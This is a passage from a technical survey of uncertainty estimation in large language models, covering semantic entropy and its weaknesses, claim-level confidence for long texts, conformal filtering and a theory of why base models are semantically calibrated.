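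Li and Du (2026) point out in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* that the order of the answers can also affect the entropy. Suppose the entailment model matches answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If A comes first, B joins it and C starts a new group, so the discrete entropy is 0.64. If B comes first, A and C both join it and the entropy is 0.

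Long answers make such splits more likely, because two paragraphs rarely entail each other completely. If each of ten answers forms its own group, the discrete entropy is 2.30 whatever the question, so the score is uninformative. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) found a correlation of 0.83 between the length of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and the number of groups.

### Questions with several right answers

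When a question has several right answers, semantic entropy can be high even if the grouping is perfect. If a model is asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War and picks each half the time, its semantic entropy is 0.69, although it is never wrong. With $N$ equally likely right answers, the entropy is $\log N$.

Goloburda and colleagues measured this effect by rewriting each question in three ways. One version had a single right answer, and another had several, any of which was accepted. The third left out essential information, as in "When was that building constructed?", so the only correct response was to ask for clarification. The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy.

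| Model | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.782 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.804 | 0.738 | 0.734 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.767 | 0.761 | 0.715 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.648 | 0.745 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.731 | 0.620 | 0.715 |

When questions had several right answers, the AUROC fell most for the two strongest models. Goloburda and colleagues suggest that a small model may have learned only one of the answers and keep giving it, while a larger one has learned several and alternates between them. If so, the problem will get worse as models learn more. The AUROC of GPT-4.1's stated confidence also fell, from 0.92 to 0.63. A smaller test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, using only methods that need no token probabilities, found the same decline.

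Unclear questions cause the opposite error, making entropy too low. The models almost never asked for clarification, and tended to settle on one interpretation and repeat it. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found that current measures of uncertainty did little better than chance on ambiguous questions. One remedy is to estimate separately how ambiguous a question is. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding this estimate improved the prediction of errors for every model and dataset tested, although the training required questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or not.

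### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated confident errors from the rest. They sampled 15 answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. Four models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families answered questions from TriviaQA and SciQ. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors.

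An AUROC near or below 0.5 follows almost directly from the definition, since these errors have hardly any entropy while some right answers vary. P(True) did somewhat better on them, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.75, and a classifier trained on the model's internal states reached 0.75 to 0.86. Adding a second model's internal states improved the classifier further.

Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, Tan and colleagues found that errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Semantic entropy may therefore detect a smaller share of the errors that larger models make. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that on some datasets, when all samples agreed on an answer, it was wrong nearly half the time.

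### From a ranking score to a probability

With ten samples, semantic entropy ranges from 0 to 2.30. A value such as 0.80 cannot be read as a confidence, because it does not by itself determine how often such answers are right. Kuhn and colleagues reported the AUROC of semantic entropy instead of a Brier score because nobody can add up the probabilities of all wordings of the right answer.

Isotonic regression fitted on questions with known answers can turn the entropy into a confidence, but it gives every answer with zero entropy the same confidence. If nearly half of those answers are wrong, as in the worst datasets in *Semantic Energy*, that confidence is only a little above 0.5.

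Conformal methods instead use labelled questions to choose a cut-off or a set of acceptable answers with a guaranteed error rate, as long as new questions come from the same source. Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, combine this approach with a version of semantic entropy that adjusts for the features of each group. On TriviaQA, their score had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.65 for token entropy.

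Lamb and colleagues used the share of the largest group, which is already between 0 and 1 and can rank questions differently from entropy. Ten answers split 7, 2 and 1 have an entropy of 0.80, and ten split evenly between two meanings have an entropy of 0.69. The even split is therefore more certain by entropy, even though its largest group has a share of only 0.5, compared with 0.7. The share is a more natural starting point for calibration because it belongs to one particular answer.

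### Graded similarity and cheaper probes

Several refinements replace the yes-or-no decision about whether two answers mean the same thing with a degree of similarity. One of them, von Neumann entropy, takes a table of the similarities between all pairs of answers, divides it by the number of answers and computes the entropy of its eigenvalues. For two answers with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$, so the entropy is 0.20 when $s = 0.9$. Strict grouping would give 0 if the cut-off were below 0.9 and 0.69 if it were above. Li and Du also let an answer belong partly to several groups, so the result no longer depends on the order of the answers.

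Pawar and colleagues compared strict and graded entropy on GPT-5.4. They also tested a token-based score, which for this model measured how much the average log-probability of the tokens varied across sampled answers.

| Questions | Strict grouping | Graded similarity | Variation in token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
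| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
| Combining facts (HotpotQA) | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
| Regulatory filings (30 questions) | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

Graded similarity made the largest difference on the financial summaries and the cheques. It used the same embeddings as the strict version, so the cut-off must have hidden useful differences between the sampled answers. Token probabilities helped on most of the other datasets but failed in some cases. Depending on the dataset, between 21% and 56% of the wrong answers whose samples formed one group had a lower token score than the typical right answer.

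The other drawback of semantic entropy is the computation it requires. Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one answer, and grouping them can require up to 45 comparisons, each in both directions. Semantic entropy probes avoid this by predicting the entropy from the model's internal states during a single answer. They need repeated samples only for their training questions. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Kossen and colleagues introduced the probes in 2024 to reduce computation without losing accuracy. The table gives the average AUROC that Li and colleagues found on the eight question-answering datasets.

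| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Probe that predicts semantic entropy | 0.810 | 0.658 | 0.648 | 0.729 |
| Average token probability | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| P(True) | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| Probe that predicts correctness | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

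On three of the four models, the probe did better than the entropy it was trained to predict. An entropy computed from five samples is noisy, and a probe trained on many questions can average out some of the noise. This averaging probably does not explain the whole gap of 0.185 on Llama 3.1 8B, especially since there was no gain on the smaller Llama. The probe that predicts correctness directly had the highest AUROC of the five scores, or tied for the highest, on every model. But it needs labelled answers, and Li and colleagues trained and tested it on questions from the same dataset, the setting where such classifiers do best.

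## Confidence in each claim of a long text: the biography experiments

A short biography may contain a dozen claims, and a model can get the birthplace right and the prizes wrong. A confidence of 0.75 for the whole text could mean that about three quarters of its claims are true, or that it has a 75% chance of containing no errors. Under either meaning, the reader can't tell which claims to doubt. The chance of having no errors also falls as the text gets longer, because each added claim may be wrong. Researchers therefore split long texts into claims and estimate a confidence for each one.

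### Asking questions about each claim

Farquhar and colleagues found that measuring semantic entropy in a long text by having the model rewrite each sentence several times creates irrelevant variation. One version of a sentence may describe the person's family and another the person's profession. Their meanings then differ, so the entropy is high even if every version is true.

They tested a way around this on a small dataset called FactualBio. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little detailed coverage. The biographies averaged 442 characters, and GPT-4 also split them into 150 claims. The researchers checked each claim by hand and found that 45 were false.

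For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times in as few words as possible. Its prompt included the biography up to the claim, but not the claim itself. A program grouped the three answers and the original claim by meaning and computed the discrete semantic entropy. The claim's score was the average over the six questions. The 150 claims required 2,700 new answers.

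Suppose the claim is that an architect studied in Leiden, and the three new answers are Leiden, Leiden and Utrecht. Counting the original claim, three of the four answers agree, and the entropy is 0.56. If all four differ, the entropy is 1.39. But the entropy is also 0.56 if all three new answers are Utrecht, which is a much stronger sign that the claim is false.

The grouping rule was looser than the one for short answers. Two answers counted as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" could share a group. If more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the question received the maximum entropy.

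Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with a self-check, which asked GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, and with a version of P(True). For P(True), they showed GPT-4 the new answers, ran the prompt ten times and used the share of "yes" replies in place of the token probability. Semantic entropy had a substantially higher AUROC than both. It also gave the highest accuracy when the system rejected less than a fifth of the claims, but P(True) was slightly better when the system rejected more. The sample of 45 false and 105 true claims is small, so an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.04, even if the claims are independent.

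Most of the method's errors came from badly aimed questions, and this problem was worse in a larger test. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five models write biographies of 500 people and descriptions of 400 topics in science and geography. The best question-based scores had an AUROC of only 0.62 to 0.65 on the biographies and 0.56 to 0.59 on the other topics.

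Bouchard and colleagues attribute the poor result to the small size of the claims. "Katherine Ryan was an actor" is a single fact, but "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, since she is also a comedian and a writer. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" contains the answer. Farquhar and colleagues had used larger claims and asked six questions about each, while Bouchard and colleagues asked one. The poor result therefore applies to a version of the method with fewer questions, tested on claims that suit it less well.

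### Keeping only the doubt about the fact

Token probabilities take much less computation to use. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* that these probabilities mix uncertainty about which claim to make next, how to word it, and what the fact is. Only uncertainty about the fact suggests an error. Their measure, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), is meant to remove the other two.

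At each word, the method takes the model's ten most probable alternatives and puts each in place of the chosen word. An entailment model compares the new text with the original. If the new text entails the original, the alternative has the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, the alternative is a rival fact. If neither holds, the alternative would have begun a different kind of claim, and the method ignores it:

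$$\text{CCP} = \frac{\text{probability of words with the same meaning}}{\text{probability of words with the same meaning} + \text{probability of rival facts}}$$

Suppose a model has written "She graduated in" and gives "law" a probability of 0.3, "jurisprudence" 0.1, "history" 0.1 and "1932" 0.5, then writes "law". The raw probability of 0.3 is low largely because half of the total went to a year, which does not conflict with a law degree. CCP excludes the year and counts "jurisprudence" as agreeing with "law", which gives (0.3 + 0.1) / (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.8.

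Function words such as "the" get a CCP of 1. The confidence in a claim is the product of the CCPs of its words. This works for a short claim but is a problem for a whole reply.

Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies of 100 famous people. FactScore, an automatic checker that compares each claim with Wikipedia, provided the labels for the English texts. The table gives the AUROC.

| Model | CCP | Probability of the claim's words | P(True) |
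|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Jais 13B | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The lower result for GPT-3.5 may be partly due to OpenAI's interface, which returned only five alternatives per token. CCP also did better than the other measures on Chinese, Arabic and Russian biographies. It added 3 to 8% to the running time, not counting the time taken to split the text into claims.

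On 100 English claims labelled by people, CCP reached an AUROC of 0.78 and FactScore itself 0.72. That is too few claims to show that a model's own probabilities are better than a checker with access to Wikipedia. CCP also misses confident errors, because the model then gives the rival facts almost no probability. Fadeeva and colleagues tested only how well the scores rank claims, not whether the scores are calibrated.

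### Looking for support in other samples

A simpler approach is to have the model write the whole text several times and check whether the other versions support each claim. SelfCheckGPT made this popular in 2023. Its test data consist of 238 biographies by GPT-3.5, with 1,908 sentences in total (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026, *SelfCheck-Eval*). People rated 27% of the sentences accurate, 33% slightly inaccurate and 40% seriously inaccurate. The large middle group shows that even a single sentence often mixes true and false claims. Bouchard and colleagues found about five claims per sentence, and their scores ranked claims better than they ranked sentences.

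The basic confidence is the share of samples that support the claim. But a sample can fail to support a claim in two ways, by contradicting it or by not mentioning it. *FactualBio*'s designers had treated differences in what the model mentions as noise, which suggests leaving out the samples that don't mention the claim. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) tested both versions:

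$$\frac{\text{supporting}}{\text{all samples}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{\text{supporting}}{\text{supporting} + \text{contradicting}}$$

If three samples support a claim and seven don't mention it, the first formula gives 0.3 and the second gives 1. On Llama 3 8B's biographies, the first had an ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.83, while the second had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.64. Bouchard and colleagues also found that checking for support worked better than checking for the absence of contradictions. A claim's absence from other samples is therefore evidence against it, probably because well-documented facts appear in most samples. However, the first formula gives low confidence to details that are true but obscure.

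The table shows Bouchard and colleagues' results on biographies. To measure a claim's support, an entailment model estimates the probability that each of ten other samples implies the claim, and the ten probabilities are averaged.

| Model | True claims | AUROC, support | AUROC, questions | AUROC, stated confidence | ECE, support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
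| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69% | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

More complicated scores, which map the links between all claims and all samples, were at most 0.01 better. Five samples were almost as good as ten. On science and geography, the AUROC of support was lower, between 0.67 and 0.72.

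The approach is less suited to mathematics. Muhammed and colleagues found that current methods detected wrong solutions to competition problems but often failed to recognise correct ones. Correct solutions can use different steps, so a correct step in one sample may not appear in the others. *DECK* (2026) lists matching claims across reworded samples as an open problem even for ordinary facts.

### Deleting claims until the text is probably free of errors

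Someone publishing a text may want false claims removed rather than a confidence score beside each claim. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes conformal filtering, which deletes claims that score below a cut-off. The method uses labelled texts to set the cut-off so that a chosen share of the filtered texts, such as 90%, contain no errors.

For each of $n$ calibration texts, people label the claims as true or false. The method then records $r$, the score of the highest-scoring false claim. Suppose a biography has true claims with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and false ones with scores of 0.8 and 0.2. Its $r$ is 0.8, because a filter must delete every claim with a score of 0.8 or lower to remove both errors. This also deletes two of the three true claims. A text without false claims gets the lowest possible $r$.

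If $\alpha$ is the share of texts that may still contain an error, the cut-off is the $k$-th smallest of the recorded values, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration texts and a target of 90%, $k$ is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest value.

This works because, if a new text comes from the same source as the 99 calibration texts, its $r$ is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the values are ranked from lowest to highest (leaving ties aside). In 90 of those places, its $r$ is no higher than the cut-off, so the filter deletes all the false claims in the text. The filtered text is therefore free of errors with a probability of 90%. With fewer than nine calibration texts, the filter could guarantee 90% only by deleting everything.

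The argument holds even if the scores are inaccurate or the claims depend on each other, because it treats each text as one unit. But the new texts must resemble the calibration texts, so a filter calibrated on biographies of famous people has no guarantee for those of obscure people. Even on a mixture of both, 90% is an average, and the biographies of obscure people could contain errors much more often. The result also varies with the calibration texts. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 texts into halves for calibration and testing, the share of error-free texts had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

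The filter has to delete more claims when the confidence scores are poor at separating true claims from false ones. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 GPT-4 outputs from each of three datasets and scored each claim by how many of five other samples contained it. Only about a quarter of the biographies were free of errors before filtering, and raising this to 80% required deleting about half of the claims. One biography of a Romanian activist and historian was reduced to the years of his birth and death, his nationality, his region and his political activity. An improvement of about 15 percentage points required deleting a quarter of the claims in answers to questions that people had typed into Google, while a similar improvement on mathematics problems required deleting a tenth.

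Bouchard and colleagues applied a filter without a guarantee to Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies. Deleting the lower-scoring half of the claims raised the share of true ones from 72% to about 90%. Of every 100 claims, the filter deleted about 27 true ones and 23 false ones. The researchers warn that the edited text also sounds more confident, because readers no longer see which claims were doubtful. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) proposes training the model to attach a confidence to each claim as it reasons, so that it can leave out the doubtful ones itself.

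### How well calibrated the scores are

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* measured confidence in a claim as the share of samples that supported it, and found an ECE between 0.10 and 0.14 on biographies by three small models. P(True) was much worse, with an ECE between 0.25 and 0.36. Whole texts looked better calibrated than single claims. For Llama 3 8B, the ECE was 0.10 for single claims and 0.06 when the average confidence in each biography was compared with its share of true claims. Averaging lets overconfidence in one claim cancel underconfidence in another.

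Some of the measured error comes from the labels. Splitting the text into claims seems reliable. When Bouchard and colleagues checked 410 claims by hand, they found that one misrepresented the original text and 13 made no sense without context. Three other claims had been left out. Fact-checking the claims seems less reliable. Two automatic graders agreed on 89 to 92% of them, and Fadeeva and colleagues found that FactScore matched human labels only 77% of the time.

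Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, worked out what wrong labels do to the AUROC. If true and false claims are equally common and a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong at random, a true AUROC of $A$ falls by about

$$\varepsilon\,(2A-1)$$

If a random 10% of the labels are wrong, an AUROC of 0.80 would appear as 0.74. If the mistakes are not random, the AUROC can change by as much as $2\varepsilon$, or 0.20 here. Random mistakes also make a calibrated score look overconfident. Among claims with a confidence of 0.9, 90% are true, but the grader would mark only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% as true. Grading mistakes could therefore account for much of an ECE of about 0.10.

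Evaluating claims from different texts together can also hide a method's failure to separate true claims from false ones within each text. Suppose a biography of a famous person has nine true claims and one false one, all with a confidence of 0.9, and a biography of an obscure person has five true and five false, all with 0.5. The confidences are perfectly calibrated, and the AUROC over all 20 claims is 0.74. But within each biography, every claim has the same confidence, so a reader can't use it to tell which ones to doubt.

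Amit and colleagues measured how well a model's confidence ranks right entries above wrong ones within a single long answer. They used answers that a program can check exactly, such as matrix products, complements of DNA sequences and the outputs of Python functions. They tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and many had an AUROC within one answer of between 0.45 and 0.7, often little better than chance. Reasoning models got more entries right than ordinary versions of the same models, but their confidence ranked the entries less well. These tasks test computation rather than memory, and the confidences came from token probabilities or the model's own judgement, so agreement between samples might do better on biographies.

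Errors within one answer also tended to occur together. When 15% of the earlier entries were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time. Hard problems alone would produce this pattern, and the scoring adds to it because one omitted entry shifts all the later ones out of place.

To separate these causes, Amit and colleagues edited the models' partial answers in the DNA task, where each letter has a fixed partner, so an earlier mistake doesn't change the right answer for later letters. Adding mistakes made the next letter less likely to be right, and correcting mistakes made it more likely to be right, but by a smaller amount. The accuracy of the whole preceding answer mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten letters.

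If errors cluster in this way in biographies, multiplying the confidences of the claims will usually underestimate the chance that a text has no errors. Methods that show the model its earlier text can also make its new answers agree on a mistake. In FactualBio, GPT-4 saw the preceding part of the biography when it answered the questions, so an early mistake could lead it to make the same later mistake in all three new answers.

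## Why base models are calibrated over meanings: Apple's theory and its test

Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple found that the share of a base model's samples that give a particular answer, however it is worded, usually matches the chance that the answer is right. This happens without any later correction or special training. There is no obvious reason why it should, because a base model learns only to predict the next token, and nothing in that training links "Paris" to "It's Paris". Their paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, offers a theory of why the match occurs and when it should fail.

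### From replies to meanings

The theory starts with a function $B$ that takes a question $x$ and a reply $z$ and returns a label for the reply's meaning. "1932", "It opened in 1932" and "The bridge dates from 1932" all get the same label. Adding up the probabilities of all replies with the label $k$ gives the model's distribution over meanings:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

The confidence is the probability of the most likely meaning, $k^*$. A model is semantically calibrated if

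$$P\bigl(B_x(y) = k^* \mid \pi_x(k^*) = c\bigr) = c \quad \text{for every confidence } c,$$

where $y$ is the reference answer to the question. In words, when the top meaning has a total probability of 0.7, it should be the right one 70% of the time.

The definition covers only the most probable meaning. If a model gives three meanings probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, top answers with a probability of 0.5 should be right half the time, but the definition doesn't constrain the other two probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect base models to be calibrated over the whole distribution, because a model would have to learn too many different corrections.

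$B$ could sort replies by language or by their first letter instead of by meaning, and the main theorem would still hold. But the choice of $B$ affects how easily the model can predict the label, and according to the theory, calibration depends on this.

### An overconfident model could reduce its loss

Suppose that whenever a base model gives its top meaning a total probability of 0.7, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The model could multiply the probability of every wording of its top meaning by 6/7 and that of every other reply by 4/3, which lowers the top meaning's total to 0.6. In the 60% of cases where the text continues with the top meaning, the loss rises by log(0.7/0.6), or 0.154. In the other 40%, it falls by log(0.4/0.3), or 0.288. On average, the loss falls by 0.4 × 0.288 − 0.6 × 0.154 = 0.023.

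The same calculation works for any confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$. Let the adjustment multiply the probability of every wording of the top answer by $e^\tau$, then rescale all replies so that they add up to 1. The average loss changes by

$$\log(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}) - a\tau$$

At $\tau = 0$ the change is zero and the slope is $c - a$. If the model is overconfident, the slope is positive, so a slightly negative $\tau$ reduces the loss. If $c = a$, the slope is zero. Since the curve bends upwards everywhere, no other value of $\tau$ then gives a lower loss.

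Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model as a whole is perfectly semantically calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind reduces its loss, even when $\tau$ can differ from one confidence level to the next. They also prove a version for imperfect calibration. For the logarithmic loss, it implies that such an adjustment could reduce the average loss per answer by at least $2E^2$ for a model with an ECE of $E$. The guaranteed reduction is 0.02 for an ECE of 0.1 but only 0.0008 for an ECE of 0.02, so training may do little to remove small calibration errors.

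The equivalence extends a result by Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, on predictors that give a probability for a yes-or-no outcome. They also showed that minimising a proper loss doesn't by itself guarantee calibration. In their example, half the data points are negative and lie evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half are positive and lie evenly between −1 and 3. Any point between −1 and 1 is therefore equally likely to be positive or negative. Logistic regression fits a smooth S-shaped curve, and the one with the lowest loss gives a point at 0.9 a probability of about 0.79 of being positive, instead of the true 0.5. A simple correction of the output would reduce the loss, but the corrected predictions wouldn't fit any logistic curve.

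### Which improvements training finds

A language model is much more flexible than a logistic curve, but the theorem shows only that an overconfident model can be improved, not that training will find the improvement. The theory therefore assumes that by the end of pretraining, a base model has already made every improvement that is easy to learn.

Błasiok and colleagues give reasons to find this plausible. A few extra layers could compute a simple correction to a network's output, so the developer of a thoroughly trained leading model would probably have already made any improvement available this way. They also prove that an idealised form of training, which finds the lowest possible sum of the loss and a complexity penalty, produces calibrated predictors if correcting the output adds little to the penalty. The claim that ordinary training behaves like this is a hypothesis.

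The assumption also fits the poor calibration of older image classifiers, whose developers cared about the error rate and often kept training while the loss on new images rose. Language model developers monitor the loss on held-out text, and they train on so much text that this loss stays close to the training loss. This evidence is reasonable support for the assumption but doesn't prove it.

The next question is which improvements are easy. The adjustment applies to whole replies, but a language model writes one token at a time. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore work out what it requires at each step:

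$$p_{\text{new}}(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \;\propto\; p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \times \bigl[1 + (e^{\tau}-1)\,g_i\bigr]$$

Here $g_i$ is the probability that the reply will end up with the top meaning if the model writes the token $z_i$ next.

Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital and puts 0.7 on Canberra and 0.3 on Sydney, but should put only 0.6 on Canberra. Its reply could begin with "Canberra", "Sydney" or "It's". The value of $g$ is 1 for "Canberra", 0 for "Sydney" and 0.7 for "It's", because the model would go on to name Canberra 70% of the time. The required $e^\tau$ is about 0.643, so the factors are 0.643, 1 and 0.75 respectively. After rescaling, the probability of "Canberra" falls by a seventh, that of "Sydney" rises by a third and that of "It's" stays the same. If the model begins with "It's", the correction applies to the next word.

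To make this adjustment, the network needs to estimate what its finished reply will mean, both before the first token and as it writes. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given these estimates, a very small addition to the network is enough to make the adjustment. They also assume that an adjustment requiring such a small addition is easy to learn.

For testing, they simplified the condition further and proposed that a base model should be calibrated if it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. A model that names Sydney in 60% of its samples has to be able to predict that 60%, but doesn't have to identify the correct answer.

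The theory makes three predictions. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Models trained with preferences or rewards could still be calibrated, but the theory gives no reason to expect it, because the equivalence depends on a proper loss. Step-by-step reasoning can also break calibration, because a model that needs to work out a sum usually can't predict its answer beforehand. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies had reported versions of these patterns, so the theory is partly an explanation of known results.

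### More than 650 evaluations

The test covered base and post-trained versions of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It used up to 10,000 questions from each of four datasets: GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level problems), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models).

The prompt included five solved examples written in one of three styles: a word or short phrase, a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning. The sentence examples varied in structure so that the model would word the same answer in different ways. For each question, the model wrote 50 replies at a temperature of 1. The model's answer was the meaning shared by the most replies, and its confidence was the fraction of the 50 replies with that meaning.

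For short and step-by-step answers in mathematics, a program extracted the final result and compared it as text. For all other answers, Qwen3-14B extracted the core answer from each reply, and for factual questions it also checked whether two answers agreed. The experimenters measured calibration with a smoothed version of the ECE, which averages over nearby confidences instead of sorting answers into bins.

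Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Results were similar for short phrases and full sentences, which is consistent with the theory that a model can predict its answer without predicting the exact wording. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy among these models. Accuracy was used as a proxy for scale because companies rarely publish how they trained their models. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions found that larger base models were better calibrated, but this may not apply to open answers.

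The results for Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2 show how much the reply style and post-training matter.

| Model | Base, short | Base, sentence | Base, step by step | Post-trained, short | Post-trained, sentence | Post-trained, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

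A base model can have a calibration error of 0.02 on competition problems without being able to solve them in a few characters, as long as its 50 answers disagree to about the right extent when it can't. If a base model is calibrated, answers that appear in nearly all its samples should rarely be wrong, at least on the kinds of question tested.

Ordinary overconfidence doesn't explain the errors above 0.9. To reach 0.947, a model must be almost certain of nearly every answer and wrong about nearly all of them. The experimenters noticed that Qwen models sometimes began to reason when asked for a single word, and they discarded replies that were too long. Some of the remaining replies may not have been real attempts to answer. The figures of about 0.5 for full sentences are probably a better guide.

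Many other post-trained models were also miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found for multiple-choice letters. The comparison between the three Mistral-7B versions mentioned earlier best isolates the cause. Only the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, as the theory would predict. The paper's abstract attributes miscalibration more broadly to "instruction-tuning procedures", but this comparison points to preference training in particular. But it covers only one model family, and DPO was applied after the fine-tuning, so the result can't show what DPO would do without it.

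### Why reasoning makes base models underconfident

Step-by-step reasoning raised the calibration error of all three Qwen3 base models to at least 0.2. The same models were calibrated on the same mathematics questions when they answered immediately, so the subject itself didn't cause the error. Surprisingly, the base models were underconfident when they reasoned.

Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in 60% of its attempts and makes a different mistake in most of the others. Of 50 replies, about 30 give the right answer and the other 20 are spread over many wrong ones, so the right answer is easily the most common. If most problems are like this, the most common answer is right nearly every time, but the model's confidence in it is only about 0.6. Nakkiran and colleagues describe this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always correct but had only a weak plurality.

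A user who takes one random reply to such a problem will get a right answer 60% of the time, so 0.6 is an accurate confidence for a single reply. The share of the samples is too low only as a confidence for the answer chosen by vote. Voting helps less when a model answers directly, because a model that lacks a fact can't recover it by trying again.

Such a model could reduce its loss by giving more probability to replies that reach the most common answer. But to do this from the first token, it would have to predict that answer before working through the problem. Reasoning is useful because it lets a model find an answer it couldn't have given at once, and the condition for calibration fails for the same reason.

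When post-trained models reasoned, they were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder problems. In the Qwen3 results, reasoning lowered their calibration error from about 0.5 with full sentences to between 0.10 and 0.15, probably because it made them more accurate. If a model is always certain, its calibration error equals its error rate, so every additional right answer improves its calibration. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* found that answer consistency was well calibrated in post-trained models that reason at length, a result the theory neither predicts nor excludes.

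When fewer than half of the samples give the right answer, it wins the vote only if the wrong answers are scattered. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off, using 74,944 samples from five benchmarks. Reasoning made the wrong answers more concentrated, and a wrong answer that wins the vote gets high confidence. Taking the most common of eight answers, rather than a single answer, appeared to help three times as much with reasoning off. However, the paper does not claim that the concentration of errors measurably weakened voting in its experiments. It also found that in an 8-billion-parameter model, a higher log-probability for the answer predicted correctness with reasoning off but error with reasoning on. The weights were identical in both modes, so a difference in training can't explain the reversal.

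### Can a model predict its own answers?

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed cause more directly. They added an adapter to each of five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a network while the original weights stay fixed. For every GSM8K training question, they took 50 of the model's own answers, kept only the final results, and trained the adapter to produce those results in the same proportions when given only the question. In the reasoning style, the adapter had to give the result without the working.

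The measure of success is how far the adapter's probabilities $q$ are from the model's own distribution over meanings:

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log q(k \mid x)\bigr] - H(\pi_x)$$

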